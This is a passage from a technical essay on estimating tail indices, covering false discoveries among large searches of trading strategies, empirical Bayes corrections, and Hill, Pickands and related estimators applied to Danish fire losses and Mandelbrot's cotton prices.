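In the published paper, Chordia and colleagues conclude that researchers searching for strategies should require a t-statistic of at least 3.8 for alphas and 3.4 for the regressions. They estimate that about 45% of discoveries will be false if researchers ignore how many strategies they tried. The draft put the figure as high as 91%, because it counted as false every alpha whose t-statistic passed 1.96 but not 3.79. The published estimate also refers to a different population, the strategies researchers could plausibly have studied, which the paper infers by combining the generated strategies with published ones. None of these numbers gives information about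 ν, because the thresholds protect only against luck.

### What counts as one strategy

All but 12,239 of the signals in the draft have the form (x₁ − x₂)/x₃, because three items can be combined in far more ways than two. A signal drawn uniformly from the list therefore has this form 99.5% of the time. Nobody chose that proportion on economic grounds. If the list had stopped at two items, or gone on to four, a random strategy would have been drawn from a different mix of formulas.

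Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, controlled the mixture of strategies more deliberately. They assembled 136,192 strategies in six families, and built the past-return and ticker families to be comparable in size to the accounting family. The past-return strategies pick four of the previous 20 quarters and rank companies by a statistic of their returns in those quarters. The ticker strategies sort companies by a letter of their stock-market abbreviation, which should be useless, so they serve as a control group.

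| Signal | Weighting | Strategies | 5th to 95th percentile of average return (% a year) | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting ratios | Equal | 29,314 | −7.0 to 3.7 | 91.0% |
| Accounting ratios | Value | 29,314 | −4.5 to 3.9 | 0.3% |
| Past returns | Equal | 19,402 | −5.3 to 2.1 | 8.6% |
| Past returns | Value | 19,402 | −3.4 to 4.3 | 0.1% |
| Ticker letters | Equal | 19,380 | −0.9 to 0.8 | 0.0% |
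| Ticker letters | Value | 19,380 | −2.2 to 1.6 | 0.0% |

The t-statistics of the ticker strategies closely fit a standard normal distribution. Chen and Dim describe those of the equal-weighted accounting strategies as "too fat tailed to be consistent with the null", the hypothesis that no strategy has any real return. These accounting strategies make up 22% of the space but 91% of the top 1%, which Chen and Dim selected by predicted return relative to risk. Expressed like Υ, the odds that a strategy in the top 1% belongs to this family are 37 times the odds for a strategy picked at random.

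Here too, "fat tailed" means wider than luck alone would produce. Chen and Dim modelled true performance as a mixture of two normal distributions, which always has a thin tail by the standard of a power-law test. Neither they nor Chordia and colleagues estimated a tail index.

Published percentiles allow a rough check of the tail's shape. Chen reproduces a table by Yan and Zheng, who scored 18,113 equal-weighted accounting strategies. On the negative side, the t-statistic for alpha is −3.48 at the most extreme 10%, −7.65 at the most extreme 1% and −11.08 for the most extreme strategy. If the tail were a power law, the step from 10% to 1% would imply a ν of about 3, and the step from 1% to the most extreme strategy about 14. On the positive side the two values are 3.3 and 6.6. A power law would give the same ν at both steps, so these tails are probably thinner than any power law, even though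 some t-statistics exceed 10 in magnitude. Chen also finds that an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, is a good fit for the t-statistics above 2 (the usual level for publication) among 200 published strategies.

The weighting rule affects the results as much as the choice of signal does. Chen scored the same 29,000 or so accounting signals with equal weights and with value weights. The t-statistics for average returns are beyond ±2 for 32.5% of the equal-weighted strategies and 10.7% of the value-weighted ones. This difference affects the dispute over false discoveries. If every strategy were worthless, about 5% would still pass that threshold, so luck can account for at most 5/32.5, or 15%, of the equal-weighted discoveries. A refinement lowers this bound to 9%. For value weights, the two bounds are 47% and 41%. Someone sampling strategies for the test would have to decide whether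 to count one signal with two weightings as one strategy or two.

Some of these decisions affect ν less than they affect everything else. Suppose the probabilities that two sampling rules assign to any given strategy differ by at most a factor of 10. Then Pr(X > x) also differs by at most a factor of 10 at every x, so it falls as the same power of x under both rules. The share of unethical strategies and the level where the power law begins can still change a great deal. If the ratio between the two rules' probabilities has no limit, ν can change too.

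### Return or t-statistic

The sample should record whatever the search maximises. In the draft by Chordia and colleagues, the strategy with the largest average return has a t-statistic of −4.40, well short of the record of 5.41, so maximising returns and maximising t-statistics select different strategies.

Average returns and t-statistics can also have different tails. Suppose a strategy earns almost nothing over T months except for one enormous return R. Its average return is R/T, which grows without limit as R does. Its standard deviation is about R/√T, so its standard error is about R/T and its t-statistic is about 1, however large R is. Fat-tailed luck in monthly returns fattens the tail of average returns but largely cancels out of t-statistics, so a thin-tailed sample of t-statistics is no evidence that returns have thin tails.

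A t-statistic also depends on the length of the record. A strategy with an average annual return of half its annual standard deviation has an expected t-statistic of 1.6 after 10 years and 3.2 after 40. The ratio of average return to standard deviation, known as the Sharpe ratio when returns are measured against a safe investment, doesn't grow with the length of the record in this way.

### Separating payoffs from luck

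A measured payoff is a true payoff plus an error, so a search that selects for high measurements also selects for lucky errors. Chen and Dim correct for this with empirical Bayes methods, which use all the measurements to estimate how much of each is luck. In the simplest case, true performance is normal with mean zero, and each t-statistic adds an error with variance 1. If V is the variance of all the t-statistics, the best estimate of a strategy's true performance is (1 − 1/V) times its t-statistic. For the ticker strategies, V is about 1, so the estimate is about zero even for the best one. Chordia and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.82 for alphas, which makes V 3.3, so the estimate is 70% of the t-statistic.

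The tail of the true payoffs changes this correction. If the errors are normal with standard error s, the best estimate of the true payoff behind a measurement x is

x + s² · (slope of the log density of the measurements at x)

For a normal distribution, the slope is proportional to −x, so the correction removes the same fraction of every measurement. For a power law, the slope is −(ν + 1)/x, so the correction is (ν + 1)s²/x. This shrinks as x grows, so noise makes up only a small part of a very large measurement.

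Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) estimated the tail of the true payoffs in *A/B Testing*, using about 1,505 experiments in which Microsoft tested changes to its search engine Bing on a share of users. They assumed that true quality follows a Student's t distribution and added normal error. The best-fitting ν was between 1 and 2, so the fitted distribution of true quality has infinite variance. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), an overview by four of the same authors, reports a ν of 1.31, with a scale of 0.003% and a typical standard error of 0.022%.

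With these values, measurement error obscures most of the distribution. Error alone exceeds two standard errors 2.3% of the time, while true quality exceeds that level 1.0% of the time. At three standard errors the figures are 0.13% and 0.6%, so the power law is visible only among the largest measurements. For a result six standard errors above zero, the formula gives a true effect of about 5.6 standard errors. A normal distribution with roughly the mean and variance of the Bing data would give 2.4, so wrongly assuming a normal tail would more than halve the estimated value of the best ideas.

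Normal error therefore leaves ν unchanged far enough into the tail, but a sample may not extend that far. Fat-tailed error is worse because it can produce a power law in the measurements when the true payoffs have none. One safeguard is to measure everything twice. Azevedo and colleagues describe a method by Coey and Cunningham, who randomly split the users of each experiment into two groups and use the result in one to predict the result in the other. If the errors in the two groups are independent, luck in the first does not carry over to the second.

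Another safeguard is to simulate the results that luck alone would produce. Chordia and colleagues subtracted each strategy's alpha from its returns and drew months at random, keeping the returns of all strategies in a month together. The 99th percentile of the t-statistics averaged 2.35 in the simulations and was 4.03 in the real data. This gap shows that some alphas are real but not how many. When they tested the comparison on artificial data in which 5% of strategies had a real alpha, it could suggest that 32% did.

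The measurement budget is also limited. Azevedo and colleagues show that a company looking for good ideas does best with a few large experiments when ν is large enough for the third moment to be finite. When the third moment is infinite, it does better to test many ideas on fewer users each, because even a small experiment can detect the rare huge success. Someone estimating ν rather than looking for winners faces a similar trade-off, but noisier measurements make the power law visible only further out in the tail.

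Correcting for noise does not help if the payoffs change after the sampling. The top 1% of strategies that Chen and Dim selected each year earned 8.17% a year up to 2005 and 2.03% afterwards. Their predictions were accurate before 2004 and too high later, probably because information technology had made share prices reflect company accounts more quickly.

### Near-duplicates

Many of the two million strategies are similar, so they don't provide two million independent pieces of evidence. Seven of the 20 strategies that Chen and Dim's method ranked highest in 2003 bet against companies whose interest expense had grown, and they differ only in which balance-sheet item they divide the increase by. In the past-return family, each choice of four quarters shares three quarters with 64 other choices. Similar strategies tend to be lucky at the same time, so their errors are correlated.

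Duplicates reduce the precision of an estimate of ν. If the exceedances come in groups of ten near-copies, 200 of them carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The loss depends on whether strategies have extreme payoffs together, and an average correlation is a poor measure of that. The returns of the strategies in Chordia and colleagues' draft have an average pairwise correlation of 3%, but an average over trillions of pairs can be low even if every strategy closely resembles dozens of others.

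Beale and colleagues measure this with the extremal dependence coefficient, χ. Take pairs of strategies a fixed distance apart and replace each payoff by its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call the two ranks U and V. For a high level u,

χ(u) = Pr(U > u | V > u) = (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u)

where C(u, u) is the probability that both ranks are at most u. The coefficient χ is the limit of χ(u) as u approaches 1. It is 1 for exact duplicates. For independent strategies χ(u) is 1 − u, so χ is 0. Beale and colleagues interpret 2 − χ as roughly the number of independent extremes in the pair. Since χ uses only ranks, it does not depend on whether the payoffs have fat tails.

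In practice one estimates χ(u) at a level such as u = 0.95, which can mislead. For two normal payoffs with a correlation of 0.5, χ(0.95) is 0.24, χ(0.999) is 0.05 and the limit as u approaches 1 is 0. For two payoffs that jointly follow Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom and have the same correlation, the limit is about 0.25. The two cases look similar at the 95% level, but only in the second do the very largest payoffs still occur together about a quarter of the time.

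An extremogram plots the estimated χ(0.95) against the distance between strategies. It starts at 1 for distance zero and should fall as the distance grows. Beale and colleagues illustrate it with a strategy space of all the points between 0 and 1,000. They drew an independent normal payoff for each of the 1,001 whole numbers, joined neighbouring values with straight lines, and read off the payoff at every tenth of a unit, which gave about 10,000 points. In four simulated examples, the extremogram dropped sharply and was negligible beyond a distance of about 1. They conclude that points at least two units apart are effectively independent at extreme levels, which leaves about 500 usable points out of the 10,000.

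The example also shows how an infinite space can behave like a small one. A straight line segment is highest at one of its ends, so the best strategy is always at a whole number. Its payoff is the largest of 1,001 normal draws, typically 3.1, however finely the search divides the interval.

Real strategies are harder to place on a line, and the extremogram needs a measure of the distance between them. It also assumes that dependence at a given distance is the same everywhere in the space, which Beale and colleagues acknowledge won't be true of real payoffs. For trading strategies, one could measure closeness by the correlation between monthly returns and keep one strategy from each highly correlated group. This changes the sampling rule again, because it gives less weight to the crowded parts of the space.

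### What a random sample misses

Suppose that 99.9% of a space has standard normal payoffs and the remaining 0.1% has Pareto payoffs with ν = 3. The whole space is fat-tailed, but a random sample of 10,000 strategies contains only about ten from the Pareto part. In 92% of such samples, no payoff is above 5, so most would look normal. In a search of a million strategies, the typical best payoff is about 10, compared with 4.8 if all payoffs were normal. A sample much smaller than the search can therefore fail to reveal the region that the best strategy comes from.

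An optimiser that moves from each strategy to a better neighbour departs further from the sample because it doesn't draw at random. In the 1,000-unit example, it climbs until it reaches a peak. A payoff between two whole numbers is a weighted average of two independent values, so it is usually less extreme than either. The payoff exceeds 3 at about one in 4,100 randomly drawn points and about one in 250 peaks. The random sample therefore describes the space accurately but understates by a factor of 16 how often peaks exceed 3.

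A search can also produce portfolios that are not on the sampled list, by combining strategies. If 100 strategies have equal Sharpe ratios, equal volatility and pairwise correlations of 3%, a portfolio of all of them has a Sharpe ratio five times as high as any one of them. Chen and Dim's portfolio of the top 1%, which is not itself one of the 136,192 strategies, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.46 from 1983 to 2020. If the software can combine strategies, the sample has to include combinations, and there are too many of those to list.

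## Estimating a tail index: Danish fire insurance losses

Once someone has a sample of payoffs, the next step in the proposed test is to estimate ν. Statisticians have often done this with insurance losses, and Danish fire losses have been their standard exercise for almost 30 years. Even careful estimates from this one data set can differ widely.

The data are 2,156 Danish fire losses above one million kroner from 1980 to 1990. Each loss includes buildings, contents and lost profits. All amounts below are in millions of kroner at 1985 prices. The largest loss is 263. In 1997 McNeil used the data to price a "layer" of reinsurance, a contract that pays the part of each loss between 50 and 200. Only six losses fell in that range, so the price depends heavily on the shape of the fitted tail.

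### Two plots

An exponential quantile plot shows whether the tail is heavier than exponential. The analyst sorts the losses and plots each one against the value expected at the same rank in an exponential sample. Exponential data would fall roughly on a straight line, but the Danish losses clearly curve because the largest ones are much too far apart. Of these losses, 109 exceed 10, by about 14 on average. If those excesses were exponential, the largest would typically be about 65, and the chance of one as large as the actual largest excess, 253, would be roughly one in a million.

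The mean-excess plot shows the average excess over a threshold v for many values of v. If the excesses over some lower threshold u follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape ξ below 1, the average excess over v is

e(v) = (σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

This is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so a rising plot points to a fat tail. McNeil's plot rises throughout and straightens above 10, and perhaps again above 20. He left out the last three points because each would have averaged at most three losses.

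The mean excess plot is more useful for ruling out an exponential tail than for establishing a power law, because the mean excess of a lognormal also rises. Resnick (1997) pointed out in *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses* that the plot also requires a finite mean.

### Four estimators

Let X₁ be the largest payoff in the sample, X₂ the second largest, and so on. The Hill estimator of ξ uses the k largest:

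H = (1/k) · [ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)]

A power law becomes exponential on a logarithmic scale. If payoffs above the threshold u are exactly Pareto with tail index ν, the probability that ln(X/u) exceeds z is e^(−νz). The log ratios are therefore exponential with mean 1/ν = ξ, so their average estimates ξ and the inverse of that average estimates ν.

Suppose the six largest payoffs in a sample are 60, 30, 24, 15, 12 and 10, and k = 5.

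1. Divide the top five by the sixth, which gives 6, 3, 2.4, 1.5 and 1.2.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives 1.79, 1.10, 0.88, 0.41 and 0.18.
3. Average them. H is 0.87, so the estimate of ν is 1.15.

The standard error of an average of k exponentials with mean ξ is ξ/√k, which is 0.39 here. A 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.11 to 1.63, so ν could be anywhere from 0.6 to 9.

The Hill estimator depends on where zero is, though not on the unit of measurement. If we add 10 to all six payoffs, the estimate of ν rises from 1.15 to 1.79, although the shift doesn't change the true ν. Fire losses have a natural zero, but a strategy's score may not, so an analyst who measures returns relative to a benchmark will get a different estimate from one who doesn't.

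The Pickands estimator, from 1975, avoids this problem by using differences between payoffs:

ξ = log₂[(Xₖ − X₂ₖ) / (X₂ₖ − X₄ₖ)]

For a power law, halving the rank multiplies the payoff by 2^ξ, so each gap is 2^ξ times the one below it. If the 25th, 50th and 100th largest payoffs are 40, 20 and 10, the gaps are 20 and 10, and ξ is 1. For exponential payoffs, the two gaps are equal on average, so the estimate is near zero. The formula also works when ξ is negative, but it wastes information by using only three of the 4k largest payoffs.

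Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan proposed the moment estimator in 1989. It starts from Hill and adds a correction. Let M₁ be the average log ratio, which is H, and M₂ the average of the squared log ratios. Then

ξ = M₁ + 1 − ½ · 1/(1 − M₁²/M₂)

For exponential log ratios, M₂ is twice M₁², so the correction is zero and the formula reduces to Hill's estimator. When payoffs have an upper limit, the correction makes the estimate negative. For the six payoffs above, the moment estimate of ξ is 0.18, compared with Hill's 0.87, mainly because five log ratios are far too few to estimate the correction reliably.

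McNeil used maximum likelihood for the generalised Pareto distribution. The analyst chooses a threshold u, computes the excesses y₁, …, yₖ, and finds numerically the values of σ and ξ that maximise

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · [ln(1 + ξy₁/σ) + … + ln(1 + ξyₖ/σ)]

This method also allows ξ to be zero or negative, and its standard error for ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k. The next table compares the four when ν is 4 (ξ = 0.25), assuming the tail fits the model exactly and the sample is large enough for the standard formulas to hold.

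| Estimator | Tails it can describe | Standard error of ξ from the top 100 payoffs | Payoffs needed for a standard error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Fat only | 0.025 | 100 |
| Moment | All | 0.10 | 1,700 |
| Generalised Pareto likelihood | All | 0.125 | 2,500 |
| Pickands | All | 0.37 | 22,000 |

Hill is so precise because it assumes a power law. It returns a positive ξ for any sample, including thin-tailed ones. It gives a ν of about 5.5 from the top 1% of a large exponential sample with mean 1, and about 7.7 from the top 1% of a standard normal sample. Putting 5.5 into the formula for Υ with γ = 0.2 gives 2.7, but the true limit is infinite. Resnick recommends the moment estimator in such cases, and considers a heavy-tailed analysis doubtful if that estimate is negative or very close to zero. The proposed test should therefore check for a fat tail with one of the other three methods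 before using Hill.

All four methods need individual payoffs, but some software may record only the best payoff in each batch of m. For large x, the probability that the best of m payoffs exceeds x is about m times the probability that a single payoff does, so batch maxima have the same ν as individual payoffs. In *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima*, Neves and Xu (2025) apply the Hill formula to the largest batch maxima. In one simulation, they drew 10,000 Pareto payoffs with ν = 4, divided them into batches of up to 100, and used only the top quarter of the batch maxima.

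### What the threshold did to the price

McNeil fitted the generalised Pareto distribution above 30 thresholds and tabulated the results for five. The one-in-1,000 loss is the level that one in 1,000 losses above one million should exceed. The price is the expected payout per loss above one million, calculated as the area under the tail function between 50 and 200 million. Albrecher and Beirlant give the same formula.

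| Threshold | Losses above it | ξ (standard error) | ν | One-in-1,000 loss | One-in-10,000 loss | Price of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 (0.07) | 1.5 | 129 | 603 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 1.4 | 147 | 770 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 (0.10) | 1.6 | 122 | 524 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 2.0 | 95 | 306 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 1.5 | 103 | 477 | 0.15 |

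There were about 196 losses a year, so the expected annual payout is 25 million kroner with a threshold of 10 and 47 million with a threshold of 4. The estimates of ξ behind those two payouts differ by about one and a half standard errors. Estimates of loss size vary more beyond the data. They are within about 20% of one another for the one-in-200 loss, but for the one-in-10,000 loss the highest is 2.5 times the lowest.

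Fitting one curve to all 2,156 losses is worse. An ordinary Pareto distribution puts the price at 0.41 and a lognormal at 0.10, because the small losses dominate the fit and the contract depends on the large ones. (McNeil's table appears to have these two prices the wrong way round. Integrating the fitted Pareto tail gives 0.41.)

A single loss can also change the estimates a great deal. When McNeil removed the largest loss and refitted the model to losses above 10, ξ fell from 0.50 to 0.39 and the price from 0.13 to 0.09. When he instead added an imaginary loss of 350, ξ rose to 0.60 and the price to 0.19. The Hill estimator is less sensitive because it uses the logarithms of the losses. Removing the largest loss, 263, from the 109 losses above 10 lowers the Hill estimate of ξ by only about 0.025. In a sample of strategies, the top few scores therefore need checking by hand, because a software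 bug that produces one absurd payoff can change the estimated tail.

McNeil thought a sensible threshold would be between 4 and 10. The model fits better above 10, but he suggested that an insurer might prefer 4 for safety. He also noted that a company facing competition has a reason to choose 10, because it gives a lower price. He concluded that nobody should fully automate the choice. The owner of a pricing algorithm would have a similar incentive to pick the threshold that makes the search look safe, so a regulator should ask for estimates at many thresholds.

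### Resnick's reply

Resnick's reply to McNeil appeared in the same issue of the journal. He began with a Pareto quantile plot, which shows the logarithm of each loss against the exponential quantiles. For a power law, this is a straight line with slope ξ. The 2,156 losses gave what he called a remarkably straight plot, and a fitted line gave ν = 1.39. (A straight line on a logarithmic scale can be a poor way to estimate ν, even when it looks convincing.)

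Resnick then turned to Hill plots, which show the estimate for every value of k. The usual advice is to look for a range of k in which the estimate is stable, but the plots are often so jagged that he called finding one "more guesswork than science". He suggested two remedies. The first is to replace the estimate at k with the average of the estimates from k + 1 up to 2k or 3k. This smooths the curve, although a plain Hill estimate at 2k uses the same data as the average up to 2k and is slightly more precise. The second is to plot the estimate against θ instead of k, where k = n^θ and n is the sample size. With 2,156 losses, the largest 100 then take up 60% of the horizontal axis instead of 5%. Resnick found this rescaling unhelpful for data close to an exact Pareto distribution, because the most reliable part of the plot for such data is at the far right, where k is large.

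Resnick used all the plots to settle on ν = 1.4, or ξ = 0.71. He thought ν was unlikely to be as large as 2.0 (ξ = 0.50), the value implied by McNeil's estimate at a threshold of 10. But the 95% interval for ξ at that threshold runs from 0.22 to 0.78, which covers both values. Resnick also cited McNeil's estimate at a threshold of 20 as confirmation, but that estimate comes from only 36 losses, and its interval for ξ, from 0.13 to 1.23, is wide enough to be consistent with almost any insurance data.

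The right-hand end of the Hill plot, where the estimate uses nearly all the losses, is also hard to trust. *Testing the Pareto law through a Stein-Laplace characterization* (Bhati, Ebner and Khandelwal, 2026) reports a test on a slightly larger copy of the data, with 2,167 losses. The test uses the fact that X is exactly Pareto above 1, with tail index ν, if and only if the average of (t + (ν + 1)/X) · e^(−tX) equals νe^(−t) for every positive t. It inserts the estimated ν and adds up the squared differences between the two sides over all t. The test rejected an exact Pareto with the threshold at 1, but not at 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10. The estimate from all the losses was 1.264, with an ideal standard error of 0.027, so the end of the plot that Resnick trusted most is about five standard errors below his own figure of 1.4.

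Recent estimates from higher thresholds leave the tail index uncertain. *Goodness-of-fit testing for the Pareto type-I distribution* (2026) used the 72 largest losses and obtained 1.76 by maximum likelihood and 1.79 from the sample mean. With the ideal standard error of 0.21, the 95% interval includes both 1.4 and 2.0. *A tail-shape actuarial index based on equal level relationships* (2025) found that the character of the tail changes gradually as the threshold rises, with no clear point where the tail begins. If so, searching for one correct threshold is misguided. *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025) instead averages models with thresholds from 6 to 15, weighted by how well they fit, but still reports substantial uncertainty about the tail.

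The standard errors also assume that the losses are independent and come from one distribution. Resnick tested this in several ways, and only a rank test rejected it at the 5% level. He concluded that he had very little evidence against independence. But his formula for that test's variance divides by 8 where it should divide by 72. (With only two losses, the test statistic is either 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.25, but his formula gives 2.25.) In his data the later loss is the larger one in 45.5% of pairs. With the correct variance, this is 6.3 standard errors below the 50% expected by chance, rather than 2.1. Losses therefore tended to shrink over the decade, and a single ν for the whole period is partly an average over changing conditions.

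Norwegian fire claims indicate how much such changes can matter. *Modeling Severity and Measuring Tail Risk of Norwegian Fire Claims*, by Brazauskas and Kleefeld, fits each year from 1981 to 1992 separately, with between 407 and 827 claims a year. The generalised Pareto estimates of ξ range from 0.42 to 0.83 (ν from 2.4 to 1.2) and vary about twice as much as their standard errors would predict. The estimates also depend on the choice of model. For 1985, two ways of joining a lognormal body to a Pareto tail gave a ν of 1.21 and 0.99, so the mean is finite in the first model and infinite in the second.

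### Bias against variance

The estimate is noisy if the threshold is high, because few observations remain, and biased if it is low, because some of the observations included don't yet follow the power law. We can calculate both effects for a known distribution. The table shows the Hill estimates for Student's t with ν = 4, using different numbers of the largest payoffs in a sample of 10,000.

| Payoffs used | Typical estimate of ν | Approximate standard error | Υ from this estimate, γ = 0.5 |
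|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 2.9 | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| True value | 4 | | 5.1 |

The top row is the most misleading because it has the smallest standard error and the largest bias. An analyst who used the top tenth of the sample would report a 95% interval for ν of about 2.3 to 2.6, although the true value is 4. The estimate of ξ has the smallest average squared error when k is about 70, less than 1% of the sample.

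The error falls slowly as the sample grows. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give a formula for the best k, which for this distribution grows like the square root of the sample size. With 100 times as much data, the best k is only ten times larger, so the error falls by a factor of about three. Belzile and Davison also warn against always using a fixed percentage of the data, because the bias then never disappears, and suggest using at least about 20 exceedances.

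The formula requires knowing how fast the tail approaches a power law, which analysts of real data don't know. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold without that knowledge, and tried many of them on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova. Several gave the lowest candidate threshold, 13.6 millimetres, with 663 totals above it. One based on the Hill estimator gave 47.6 millimetres, with 54 totals above it, and restricting its search to the highest values left only 20. Looking for a stable stretch in a plot of the estimates is also unreliable, because neighbouring estimates share almost all their data and so move together, which can keep the curve level for a while by chance.

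### Correcting the bias

A different approach is to keep the low threshold and estimate the bias. Liang and Nolde (2026), in *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models*, start from the scaled log-spacings

Yⱼ = j · ln(Xⱼ/Xⱼ₊₁)

The average of Y₁ to Yₖ is the Hill estimate. In the example with six payoffs, the five values are 0.69, 0.45, 1.41, 0.89 and 0.91, and their average is again 0.87. If the power law is exact, every Yⱼ has mean ξ. If it holds only in the limit, the mean is approximately

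ξ + b · (j/(k + 1))^(−ρ)

where b is the size of the distortion and ρ, a negative number, describes how fast it disappears further out in the tail. For Student's t, ρ is −2/ν. Since ρ is hard to estimate, Liang and Nolde recommend setting it to −1. The mean of Yⱼ is then a straight line in j, and the point where the line meets j = 0 is the corrected estimate of ξ.

The correction doubles the standard error, so it needs four times as many exceedances for the same precision, but it can use a lower threshold. Liang and Nolde tested it on 1,000 simulated samples of 500 observations from each of eight distributions. The Hill estimator's 95% intervals often contained the true ξ much less than 95% of the time. Coverage of the corrected intervals was mostly close to 95%, except where the tail approached a power law very slowly. Liang and Nolde also analysed the sizes of 2,785 files downloaded from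 the internet at Boston University in the 1990s. The Hill estimate of ξ was 1.30 and the corrected estimate was 1.10, which fitted the largest 10% of files better. The corresponding values of ν are 0.77 and 0.91, both below 1, so the mean is infinite under either estimate.

*Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes, 2026) studies corrections that estimate b and ρ from a larger part of the sample and then use them to adjust the Hill estimate. In theory this removes the main bias without increasing the variance, but it needs good estimates of b and ρ. Belzile and Davison consider such quantities so difficult to estimate that using them in data analysis seems impossible. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues also accept that no class of corrected estimators is best for every distribution and threshold. When testing a strategy space, it is reasonable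 to compute a corrected estimate alongside the Hill estimate and treat a large gap between them as a sign that the threshold is too low.

### What an error in ν does to Υ

The standard error of the Hill estimate of ν itself is ν/√k. With k = 100 and an estimate of 4, the standard error is 0.4 and the 95% interval runs from about 3.2 to 4.8. If γ is known to be 0.5, this interval puts the limit of Υ, (1 + γ)^ν, between 3.7 and 7.0, ignoring any bias in the estimate. If 10% of the strategies are red, the search then picks a red one with probability between 29% and 44%.

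That calculation is optimistic because it assumes a power law. With the same 100 exceedances, the generalised Pareto likelihood gives a standard error of 0.125 for ξ. An estimate of 0.25 then has a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.495, which corresponds to a range of 2 to 200 for ν and 2.3 to about 10^35 for Υ. So 100 exceedances are barely enough to distinguish a tail with ν = 4 from an exponential one, for which Υ has no limit. The warning by Beale and colleagues about the precision of these estimates is, if anything, too mild for samples of this size.

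An error in ν can affect estimates of extreme payoffs much more than it affects Υ. Suppose the payoffs of a strategy space had the tail of the Danish losses, and two analysts estimated ν at 1.4 and 2.0. Their estimates of the one-in-10,000 payoff would differ by a factor of 2.5. But for γ = 0.5, their values of Υ would be 1.8 and 2.3, and with 10% red strategies they would put the probability of a red winner at 16% and 20%. When γ is small, ν matters even less. With γ = 0.05, the interval for ν from 3.2 to 4.8 gives a Υ between 1.17 and 1.26. An error in γ can easily be more serious than an error in ν. At γ = 0.5 and ν = 4, an error of 0.06 in γ changes Υ as much as an error of one standard error in ν.

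Overestimating ν also has different consequences from underestimating it. Insurers and dike builders who overestimate ν underestimate how often disasters occur, so *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) proposes the estimator (1 − θ)/H, with θ between 0 and 1. The probability that it overestimates ν falls exponentially as k grows, at a rate of −θ − ln(1 − θ) per exceedance. With an exact power law, k = 100 and θ = 0.2, that probability is about 2%, whereas the plain Hill estimator overestimates ν about half the time. However, the proposed estimator then has a 20% downward bias that doesn't shrink as k grows. Gösgens and colleagues prove that no other estimator that uses the same k payoffs and doesn't depend on the unit of measurement achieves that rate with less bias. A rescaled Pickands estimator does worse.

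Lowering the estimate of ν is the wrong precaution for the unethical odds ratio Υ. Υ increases with ν, so a regulator who understates ν underestimates the risk. An estimate of 4 would become 3.2, and Υ at γ = 0.5 would fall from 5.1 to 3.7. A cautious regulator should multiply the estimate by 1 + θ instead. With θ = 0.2, this raises the estimate to 4.8 and Υ to 7.0. Under an exact power law, the chance of still understating ν is then about 3%. But for Student's t with ν = 4, the Hill estimator tends to understate ν. Using the top 100 of 10,000 payoffs, even the enlarged estimate would be too low about a third of the time.

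## Large samples, wrong answers: cotton and stock prices

An estimate of ν can be wrong even with a million observations if the power law begins further out in the tail than the analyst looks. The best-known dispute about this is whether ν for market price changes is below 2, which would make their variance infinite, or near 3, which would make it finite.

The dispute began with *The variation of certain speculative prices* (Mandelbrot, 1963), which analysed daily New York cotton prices from 1900 to 1905, a daily American index of cotton prices from 1944 to 1958, and monthly New York cotton prices from 1880 to 1940. Mandelbrot measured changes in the logarithm of the price, which approximate percentage changes when they are small. Economists usually assumed that such changes were normally distributed, but cotton had far too many large ones. The average of the squared changes also kept jumping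 about instead of settling down to the variance as data accumulated. Mandelbrot proposed that the variance is infinite, so the average has no finite value to settle down to.

### Stable laws

Mandelbrot proposed replacing the normal distribution with another stable law. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from location and scale. The sum of N independent normal draws is normal, with a standard deviation √N times that of a single draw. For stable laws in general, the scale grows like N^(1/α), where the index α is above 0 and at most 2. The Cauchy has α = 1, while the normal has α = 2 and no power-law tails. Every symmetric stable law with α below 2 has power-law tails with ν = α, so its variance is infinite.

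Fama (1963), in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*, explained why this family appealed to economists. A month's price change is the sum of about 21 daily changes. If those are independent and stable, daily and monthly changes have the same shape and differ in spread. With α = 1.7, monthly changes are 6.0 times as spread out as daily ones, compared with 4.6 times for the normal. Stable laws are also the only limits for rescaled sums of independent draws from one distribution. When the variance is finite, the central limit theorem gives the normal. When it is infinite, the limit, if one exists, is one of the other stable laws.

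Mandelbrot's main evidence was a graph. For each data set, he plotted the share of price rises larger than u against u, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and did the same for price falls. Changing the scale of the data only shifts such a curve sideways, so if one stable law describes all the data, the six curves should have the same shape. He found that they were close to the theoretical curve for α = 1.7. He judged the fit by eye, and his samples were small by later standards, typically a little over 1,000 price changes.

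### Log-log regression

The same kind of graph gives a direct estimate of ν. If Pr(X > x) = c · x^(−ν), then

ln Pr(X > x) = ln c − ν ln x

which is a straight line with slope −ν. The procedure has four steps.

1. Sort the n observations from largest to smallest.
2. Plot the logarithm of i/n against the logarithm of the i-th largest observation.
3. Choose the part of the graph that looks straight.
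4. Fit a line to it by least squares. The slope with its sign reversed is the estimate of ν.

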